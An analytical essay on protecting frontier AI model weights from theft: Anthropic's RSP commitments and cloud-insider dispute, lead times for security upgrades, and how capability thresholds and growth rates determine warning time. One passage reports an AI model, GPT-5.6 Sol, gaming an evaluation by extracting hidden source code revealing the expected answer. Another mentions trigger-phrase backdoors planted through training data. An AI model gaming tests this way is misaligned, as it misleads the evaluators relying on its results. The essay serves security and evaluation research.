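Anthropic has to protect more than its own offices and servers. Amazon and Google also run Claude in their data centres, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced that Microsoft would too. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that this arrangement probably put Anthropic in breach of its policy. Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where the post appeared, and had sent Anthropic much the same argument one or two months earlier.

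Habryka's argument starts from Anthropic's promise to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams. The policy makes no exception for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are large corporations with an interest in AI. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team could walk up to the machines and alter the records of who had been there. Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights out of a machine's memory. He cited a paper in which Anthropic described what data centres would need to prevent this, and said most of these measures were not yet standard practice.

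Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers that he believed it did not have, though he didn't find its choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the revision of 14 May, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

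Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, likewise argued that the revision put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He read "insider" as including people with authorised access at partner companies, and cited the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. At this level of capability he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, so he thought it was enough to keep out most opportunistic attackers. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

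Habryka replied that almost everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought there would be more insiders at Anthropic than outside it.

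The policy defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", so the term could include a technician who services the machines. Karnofsky had taken it to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He conceded that, even after asking around, he did not know why the policy was worded that way.

His narrower reading excludes fewer people, but it brings the technician back into scope, so Anthropic would have to be protected against that technician. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic had this protection. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

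Another participant defended the cloud companies on technical grounds. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that none of its employees, however senior, can read customers' data on the machines. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

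The Nitro evidence addresses the risk that an employee logs in or misuses an administrator's account. It is less reassuring about a team that can take a machine apart with its employer's approval, and it covers only one of the three companies. Habryka's case also has a gap, because he inferred the state of the data centres from general practice and Anthropic's paper, without knowing what Anthropic had arranged with its partners. Anthropic says it requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people, protection against insiders and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

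When the discussion ended, six months after the activation, Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, and Habryka, an informed critic, still did not agree on which people the standard was supposed to stop. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. He had also come to doubt that a policy should specify security in so much detail so far in advance. Habryka proposed that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud companies, or at least define "insider".

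### Who could check the upgrade

Anthropic itself decided that it had met the standard. Under its policy, that decision was made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

Outside experts were involved, but they had no power to withhold approval. Under the standard, Anthropic had to develop plans for audits but did not have to pass one before activation. Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it has not published their findings. It also holds several recognised security certificates, which cover the general management of information security and do not certify that its defences would stop a criminal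 gang from stealing Claude. The policy's roughly annual outside review was to check whether the company had followed its procedures, and explicitly not how good the results were.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full description of the controls would help thieves. Habryka accepted that Anthropic could not give him details about its partners. But an auditor could inspect the controls in confidence and publish only whether they met the standard, and Anthropic's policy did not require such an audit.

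## How long do security upgrades take?

Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade consisted mostly of measures that a company can buy, program or tell its staff to follow. Changes to settings and rules take weeks, and changing how a whole company handles its model weights takes about a year. To stop the most capable states, a developer also needs special buildings, different chips and closely vetted staff, each of which can take several years.

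These classes are rough because most published lead times are specialists' judgements or targets rather than measurements. The lead time for SL5 could hardly have been measured, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level.

### Network restrictions and access rules: weeks

A developer can close a network connection, withdraw permissions or require a colleague's approval without buying anything. An engineer changes the settings on existing equipment, checks that the company's software still runs, and explains the new rule to the people it affects. This probably takes a few weeks, though that is a guess based on what the work involves. Anthropic also seems to have expected such changes to be quick, since its policy allowed it to move weights to an isolated network as a faster substitute if the ASL-3 controls weren't ready.

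Security upgrades are quick when they leave the building, chips and staff as they are, but this also limits which attackers they can stop. For example, a developer can cap outgoing data in software fairly quickly, but installing the hardware limits RAND recommends at SL4 may require changing the data centre's layout.

Quick restrictions can also be hard to sustain. A model on a network with no outside connection can't serve customers, and researchers who lose access to the weights can't study them. A developer might accept these limits for a month while it finishes slower upgrades, but probably not for three years.

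### Changing how a company handles its weights: about a year

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND identified eight urgent security measures and judged most of them feasible within about a year if a company prioritized them. They include writing a security plan for preventing weight theft, moving every copy of the weights to a few monitored systems, and cutting the number of people with access. They also include hardening the software through which people use the weights, watching for insider threats, adding further layers of defence, and hiring outsiders to attack the company's systems as a real adversary would.

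The eighth measure is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of a processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. RAND warned that this measure would be harder than the others.

Security teams spend much of the year finding out how people work. Before a team can delete a stray copy of the weights, it has to find the copy, learn who is using it and give them another way to do their job. Researchers may have written dozens of small programs that depend on the file's current location.

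Companies may not have made the upgrades that RAND thought feasible within a year. In May 2025, a year after RAND's advice, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own computers and laptops. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed to do. Confidential computing for weights and other key components ranked fourth in importance, two years after RAND had listed it as urgent.

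Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and they disclose that the paper's recommendations could expand their market. They have less to gain from its ranking of confidential computing than from its advice on testing and audits, so the ranking is fairly credible.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard seven months after publishing its plans and 20 months after first defining the standard. These figures are the closest thing to a measurement. Neither is an exact lead time, because some controls existed beforehand and some exceptions remained afterwards, but both are compatible with RAND's estimate of about a year.

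### Secure buildings and isolated networks

The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 concentrates on security controls that a developer must plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an addition to an existing catalogue of controls from NIST, the US government's standards agency, and left most ordinary controls for later versions. They don't estimate how many years each control in the draft takes.

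The proposed building requirements start from ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. Any room with network access to the protected models or secrets would have to meet the applicable parts of the standard. This includes ordinary offices, so a developer with researchers in San Francisco and chips in Texas would have to build secure rooms in both places.

The walls, floor and ceiling of such a room form one continuous barrier, thick enough to stop someone outside from listening in. It has no windows unless safety rules require them. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague, and they leave phones and other wireless devices outside. If protected material is kept in the open, guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes, which is a reason to consider response times before buying a site.

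An ordinary data centre is hard to convert because every opening in the walls for a pipe, air duct or power cable needs protection, and the builders would have to work around machines that the company is using to train and run models. The company could move the machines out first, but then it would need another data centre to put them in.

Shielding adds to the problem. Computers give off weak electromagnetic signals, and a spy with a good receiver can sometimes recover information from them. Fluctuations in the power supply can also reveal what a machine is doing. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want rooms shielded against radio signals and equipment installed to smooth the power supply, and they advise designing both into the building from the start.

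The racks of computers that hold the most sensitive models need shielding of their own. It must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A rack also has to take in electricity and release a lot of heat, so a developer can't just enclose an existing rack in a metal box. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels, and a weaker requirement might shorten the work.

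Inside the secure network, developers place the weights in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Researchers can't log in to an enclave to try out code. They, or AI models working for them, run most experiments in the wider secure network and send the enclave only what needs direct access to the weights.

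Each enclave must fit inside one building. A developer that trains a model across several data centres normally sends far more data between them than the enclave's limit would allow. To stay within the limit, it would have to carry the data on encrypted drives, redesign the training method, or build one site large enough for the whole job. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with a daily exchange of drives, but they call this speculative. This affects lead time because companies choose the size and location of their data centres long before they train a model there.

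### Chips that can keep their host computer out

AI models run on accelerators, chips specialised for the huge number of calculations involved. An accelerator sits in a server with an ordinary processor, called the host, which sends it data and instructions. In many designs the host can read the accelerator's memory, so a hacker who takes over the host may be able to read the model's weights.

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to the data it processes. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the host from the relevant memory before decrypting it. The chip would restore the host's access only after encrypting the result. It would also encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, reject unsigned code, and detect attempts to open or alter the hardware.

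Nvidia's Blackwell chips offered only part of this, according to the draft. They relied on a protected area in the host's processor for some of their memory isolation and code checks, and Nvidia's stated threat model excluded physical attacks. This leaves a large gap in protection against a foreign intelligence team that can get hold of the hardware.

A software update can't add a security feature that needs its own circuit, so chip designers have to include it before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. The factory then makes the chips, engineers test samples, and the AI developer buys and installs the chips. If a developer asks for the feature a month after tape-out, it will probably have to wait for the next design. It also has to persuade the chip company to include the feature, and most of that company's other customers may not want to pay for protection against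 attacks by states.

Even if a chip runs only approved operations, an attacker might combine several harmless ones in an order that gradually sends the weights out. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip check the order of operations as well. Alternatively, a developer could bundle operations into larger programs and verify each program in advance. This would complicate the developer's software, but that part of the defence wouldn't need a new chip, so it could be ready sooner.

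Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question. Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among the top ten priorities in 2026. RAND had recommended starting on such hardware two years earlier.

### Vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers

Secure rooms offer little protection against a spy who works in them. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into five levels of sensitivity, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the US government's background form for security clearances, and people in the two highest levels and their references are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

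Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If this means around the clock, each site needs 336 staff hours a week. That requires at least nine people working 40 hours each, without allowing for illness or holidays. A developer that has cleared only three people can't operate the building, even if construction is finished.

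The company also has to set up a vetting organisation, write rules for monitoring staff, and find out what it may lawfully do. Thiergart and colleagues name California and Illinois as states where privacy law may restrict monitoring, and they haven't worked out how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. According to Thiergart, a very high share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and some of them hold critical positions in which companies couldn't replace them. Her figures are informal, but if she is roughly right, a citizens-only rule would delay the upgrade much more than the interviews would.

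A developer can finish thorough vetting sooner by limiting how many people have access to model weights, which is one of the quick controls. Romeo Dean's security forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* assumed that around 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies could work with model weights at the end of 2024 (Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*). Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, though others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

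Upgrades that depend on suppliers can also be slow. Under the draft, a developer would keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to its suppliers' suppliers, and examine critical hardware, for instance with X-rays. A developer can inspect a delivery in days but may have to wait for a contract renewal to change a factory's practices. Moving the whole supply chain to the United States would take even longer. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to do this and that other controls would have to compensate.

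Attackers can also plant text in training data that teaches a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers. They say a full solution needs research breakthroughs, and nobody can predict how long those will take.

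### How long does the highest level take altogether?

In a 2024 report, RAND gave five years as an example of how long the most advanced defences might take to develop, implement and deploy. Work begun that year would then finish in 2029. RAND urged an early start partly because these defences might never be developed unless somebody asked for them. The defences it named were physical limits on bandwidth, isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that lets people use weights without copying them.

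Models that customers use over the internet are the hardest to secure. RAND said in 2024 that protecting one against the most capable attackers (SL5) was not feasible, and it called for more research on how to serve customers at that level. A developer that used a model only internally might reach SL5 sooner, since it could keep the model offline.

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, aims to make this level of protection achievable by 2028 or 2029, roughly three to five years after the group began in March 2025. In May 2025 its co-leader, Thiergart, described the aim as three years at most and ideally less, so the date may have slipped a little. She also said the work "needs to happen in one to two years", referring to when the protection would be needed. In RAND's more recent study of research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some measures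 against highly capable states might require years of preparation.

Dean is much more optimistic. In his scenario, a top-priority government effort takes the leading American and Chinese projects from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. In polls at AI security workshops, respondents broadly agreed that companies would need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that this would take more than six months even with the highest priority. The polls were anonymous, and attendees may take the threat more seriously than most security staff do.

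Dean's figure of 12 months and RAND's of five years apply to different situations. In Dean's scenario, the defenders have AI with superhuman hacking skills and the full backing of a government that has just discovered a theft. He also tests security against an attempt to steal the weights in under two months, while RAND's top attackers may spend years on one operation. But his test is stricter in requiring the defence to hold with 95% probability. His figure is best read as a lower limit on how long an emergency programme would take, which would still leave the model exposed for a year after the theft that prompted it.

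| Item | Estimated lead time | Source | Measured or a judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network restrictions and access rules | Weeks | Inferred from the work involved | Judgement |
| Most of RAND's eight urgent measures | About a year | RAND | Judgement |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 controls | 7 months from published plans, 20 from first definition | Anthropic's own dates | Measured, but the start of the work is unclear |
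| Secure buildings | Years | Thiergart and colleagues | Judgement |
| Security features in accelerators | Years | Thiergart and colleagues | Judgement |
| Intensive staff vetting and compartmentalised supply chains | Possibly years | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Judgement |
| Defences against the most capable states | For example, five years | RAND | Judgement |
| Making SL5 achievable for developers | Three to five years from March 2025 | Thiergart and colleagues | Target |
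| From level 3 to level 5 with top government priority | About 12 months | Dean | Forecast within a scenario |

Only one row in the table gives a measured upgrade time, and it covers the lower end of the security scale. Estimates for SL5 range from one to five years, and the people who made them had no finished example to check them against.

### What could shorten the wait?

If a developer starts all the work at once, and no part has to wait for another, the upgrade takes as long as its slowest part:

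lead time = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

In a made-up example, a company called Dunmore needs 12 months for software, 30 for a building and 36 for new chips. If it starts all three at once, it will be ready after 36 months. If AI halves the software time, Dunmore will still need 36 months. If it finishes the software before ordering anything else, it will need 48.

RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next, because the costs rise steeply. But it adds that companies with only a few years to climb several levels may need to start the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel. This saves Dunmore a year, although each job still takes just as long.

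AI that writes code can speed up many of the controls in the one-year class, such as new tools for researchers who are no longer allowed to copy the weights. It may also help check chip designs. It does little to speed up construction, manufacturing or interviews with an employee's former colleagues. Security teams must also review what the AI writes, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may plant text designed to mislead an AI reviewer. Every program in a weight enclave must be tested and signed, so if AI writes programs ten times faster, they could just end up waiting for review.

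Prototypes shorten the slow part more directly. A developer that builds one shielded rack or one small enclave can find out whether the cooling works and what researchers can't do there before it orders a whole building. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists, among the task force's expected results, prototypes that would work for entire computing clusters. The task force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within months of deciding to, which is possible only if someone has done the construction and chip design beforehand.

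Agreed specifications would help too, because a chip maker or builder is unlikely to invest in meeting a requirement that may change next year. Work on these specifications was still at an early stage in mid-2026. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for securing AI data centres. NIST has also drafted guidance. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, describes it as voluntary for companies and intended as a basis for later guidelines.

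### What can only governments supply?

Thiergart expects companies to reach SL4 without a joint effort with government, but not SL5. Some of the government help she proposes would just speed up companies' own work. For example, a government could exempt secure data centres from certain building regulations, offer them cheaper power, or pay for intelligence agencies to test their defences.

Companies can't simply buy other parts of a security upgrade, such as US security clearances for their staff. According to RAND's work on personnel vetting, a government agency must sponsor the applicant, whose official duties must require classified information. A private company's weights aren't normally classified, so working with them wouldn't normally qualify an employee. Thiergart also considers the clearance process too slow for the industry, so government help in its present form could make this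 part of the upgrade take longer.

Intelligence agencies also have unpublished information about foreign hackers. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share this classified intelligence with AI developers and adapt staff vetting to the developers' needs. They also want governments to fund protections that no company could justify commercially. A company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the harm, so it has a reason to spend less on security than the public would want.

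The US government also controls access to certain equipment. The National Security Agency certifies a class of network encryption devices for government bodies and their contractors, and a separate programme gives government contractors access to trusted chip factories. As a substitute for the certified encryption devices, Thiergart and colleagues suggest two commercial ones from different suppliers, connected in series so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

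Thiergart and colleagues would also have companies take on other official functions. Companies would vet their own staff, and their chief security officers would certify that secure rooms met the standard. This avoids waiting for an agency, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states, and they leave open whether self-certification means much. Changing either arrangement might require a classified contract or a new law, which a developer can't schedule.

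## How much warning does a capability threshold give?

A capability threshold helps only if a model reaches it long enough before it needs the stronger security. Write D for the detection delay, L for the lead time and M for the warning time. The exposure gap is then D + L − M, so a developer that relies on a trigger avoids a gap only if

M ≥ D + L.

It can increase M by placing the threshold further below the dangerous level. How much further depends on how fast the models improve.

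### How far below the danger must the threshold be?

Suppose that testers can express a model's capability as one number, that this number doubles every T months, and that a model needs stronger security once the number reaches a certain dangerous level. The developer sets its threshold a factor k below that level. Capability then has to double log₂(k) times between the threshold and the danger, and each doubling takes T months, so

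M = T × log₂(k).

A threshold at one eighth of the dangerous level leaves three doublings, which is a year of warning if T is four months. Putting the two formulas together gives the smallest k that leaves no exposure gap:

k = 2^((D + L) / T).

Take a developer that needs 2 months to detect the capability and 24 months to upgrade, so 26 months of warning in all. If capability doubles every 4 months, it will double 6.5 times in that period, and k must be about 90. If it doubles every 7 months, k must be about 13. Other lead times give very different results:

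| Lead time, with a detection delay of 2 months | k if T is 4 months | k if T is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11 | 4 |
| 24 months | 90 | 13 |
| 60 months | 46,000 | 460 |

One common measure of a model's capability is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. A model might become dangerous, for example, when it can do hacking jobs that take an expert a working month, or about 167 hours. A developer that needs two years to upgrade its security would then have to set its threshold at tasks of just under 2 hours if task length doubles every 4 months, or about 13 hours if it doubles every 7 months. If the upgrade took five years, which RAND gave as an example for the most advanced defences, the faster growth rate would put the threshold at tasks of 13 seconds. No one could design a sensible hacking test around tasks that short, so a developer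 facing such a long lead time would have to start work now.

These numbers illustrate the relation and aren't a forecast. Task length is only a rough proxy for danger, since a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful to someone building a weapon. The formula also doesn't account for when thieves would act. They may want a model before it reaches the dangerous level, or be unable to steal it until some time afterwards.

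### How fast are capabilities growing?

METR's regularly updated measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, define a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it would probably succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The two values of T in the example roughly cover the long-run trend and the recent one, though 89 days is shorter than either. If the horizon doubled every 89 days, the developer with the two-year upgrade would need a k of nearly 500.

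The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking separately. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026 for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than both trends predicted, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks since late 2024.

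Both organisations have few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. AISI's estimates for long tasks relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. METR's January set had 31 such tasks, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

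An error in the measured horizon may change the warning time less than one would expect. METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for noise in its task lengths might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, or two months of warning if T is 4.

The measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June was much worse. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The difference is over four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of warning at a T of 4. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

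*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

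That weakness gives some reason to doubt the growth rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work at OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks suggest. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR (2026) itself found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Such differences affect the length of the horizon more than its doubling time, because METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. Slower growth, however, would affect T directly, so if Naam is right about the abilities that matter for a threshold, developers have more warning than the table suggests. The fast estimates probably fit hacking better than biology,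 since a hacker soon knows whether an attack has worked.

There is also evidence that T is shrinking. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use in research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

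If task length followed the same pattern, T would halve. Halving T squares the required k, so the developer that needed a factor of 90 would need more than 8,000. A developer that has already set its threshold would lose half its warning time.

### Why developers find out late

Quick tests can keep D short, but only while models still fail them. A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks the ability. Once a model passes, the developer needs a harder test to find out how far the model's ability exceeds what the quick test can measure.

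Capability tests take time to build. After Mythos Preview completed an earlier simulated attack in April 2026, AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, which copies a fictional research company's network. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the models being tested solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the test was originally supposed to remain unsolved until the following year.

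Anthropic calls the resulting uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity". Its models are already in this zone for biology, where they pass most of the quick tests but the risk remains unclear. A model that answers biology questions correctly may not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory, who has to handle cells, choose materials and notice when something has gone wrong. Researchers have to test this with beginners in a laboratory.

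In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

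The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, so AI made no significant difference. In cell culture, the easiest of the three, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, and more people completed the step with AI than without it for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

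The trial does not show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial could easily miss an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because more practised users or better tools might get more out of the same models.

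The trial was also slow. In a post for METR (2026), one of its researchers wrote that it took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. If capability doubles every four months, it would nearly quadruple between the first session and publication. Anthropic, which supported the trial, says such results remain ambiguous partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends.

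The researcher proposes running trials like this about every six months to check the quick tests. Companies could release models in the meantime, on the argument that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and a developer can still tighten its safeguards. As the post says, the argument fails for decisions that can't be reversed. It therefore suits weight security poorly, because a developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights.

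AI research ability is also hard to test quickly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for capability tests, and its assessment of research ability was preliminary. The 11-week study that found the doubled pace came out six weeks after the release. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already, based on her reading of the report and the company's policy. Her reading is disputable because METR compared the pace with a later period than the threshold does, and its range starts at 1.3, below the threshold's factor of two. If she is right, Anthropic crossed the threshold before METR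 had finished collecting the data used to detect it.

### What shortens the warning

The formula for M treats progress as smooth, but developers train models in generations, and one generation can be much better than the last. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If a new model jumps by more than the factor k, it passes the early threshold and the dangerous level at the same time, so M is zero no matter how carefully the developer chose the threshold.

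A test that counts only complete success makes such jumps look bigger than they are, because a model that nearly finishes still fails. The conditions also favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that neither human defenders nor AI responded to the attack, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, so the generations clearly differed, but the result doesn't show how much they would differ against a defended company.

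Capability can also jump without a new model. In AISI's tests, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had solved before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that continues training after testing a checkpoint may therefore be relying on an outdated result. Even thresholds defined in advance can be reached close together. OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity came only seven months after its first High one.

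Companies use models internally before they release them, so anyone who estimates warning time from public release dates will start counting when the threat may already have begun. METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 times, higher than the company's earlier estimate of 1.7, because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. If a model is good enough to speed up its developer's research, a rival has reason to steal it right away. Internal use may also put the weights on more machines and give more employees a reason to work with them.

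Attackers are improving as well. So far M has ended when the model becomes dangerous enough, but it can also end when a thief can defeat the existing security, so the same model may need stronger protection sooner than its developer planned. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, within the budget of up to $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker. Ordinary customers can't use the model with its safeguards disabled, but someone who stole a comparable model could remove its safeguards and use it to try to steal the next one.

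Defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws, so it is uncertain how much this shortens the warning. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He still told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

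### Can a developer make a trigger fire early enough?

Defenders of thresholds reply that a developer can act before it has proof, which reduces D, or set the threshold lower, which raises M. They add that if the upgrade still isn't ready, the developer can pause until it is.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. The results of the wet-lab trial, which included models from the Opus 4 series, came out almost nine months later. Waiting for them would have added those months to D, and Anthropic still wouldn't have had a clear answer.

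The drawback is that a developer may protect models that don't need it. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help at most, so Anthropic may have paid for the ASL-3 controls, and slowed its researchers, earlier than necessary. That risk seems acceptable for controls that a company can put in place in about a year. Building a shielded data centre because of an ambiguous test would be harder to justify.

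Precaution also can't save more time than D. In the example with a two-year upgrade, reducing D from 2 months to zero still leaves 24 months of building, and the required k falls only from 90 to 64 at the faster rate of growth. When the lead time is long, the developer has to gain most of the time in other ways.

An early-warning threshold can give developers enough notice. The METR post distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. A developer could set a threshold for each, with the lower one far enough below the dangerous capability level to leave time to build the safeguards. Each time it halves the lower threshold, it gains another T months. Lower thresholds are also often easier to measure. A threshold at two-hour tasks would be well inside the range where METR trusts its tests, while one at 100-hour tasks would be far outside it.

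An earlier threshold brings more false alarms and earlier spending. Suppose the developer sets k at 90 because it expects a doubling every 4 months, and progress then slows to one every 7. The warning lasts 45 months instead of 26, so the controls are ready about 19 months early. If it sets k at 13 because it expects slow growth, and growth is fast, it gets only 15 months of warning and has an exposure gap of 11 months. Choosing an early threshold therefore requires a forecast of the growth rate, and the longer the upgrade takes, the further ahead the developer has to forecast.

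Capability thresholds can also give developers an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been reached. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic replaced its old policy partly for this reason, since declaring a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. An early-warning threshold could make this worse because developers must spend money while the danger still looks remote, when managers will find it easiest to read an unclear result as a negative one.

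If the warning is too short, the developer can stop making its models more capable until the new controls work. In the example with the 11-month gap, it would have to pause for 11 months. The pause must begin before the dangerous model exists, because pausing doesn't protect weights already on the servers. A developer relying on a pause therefore still needs an early threshold and a short detection delay. It also has to predict what the next training run will produce, which is difficult when capabilities increase suddenly.

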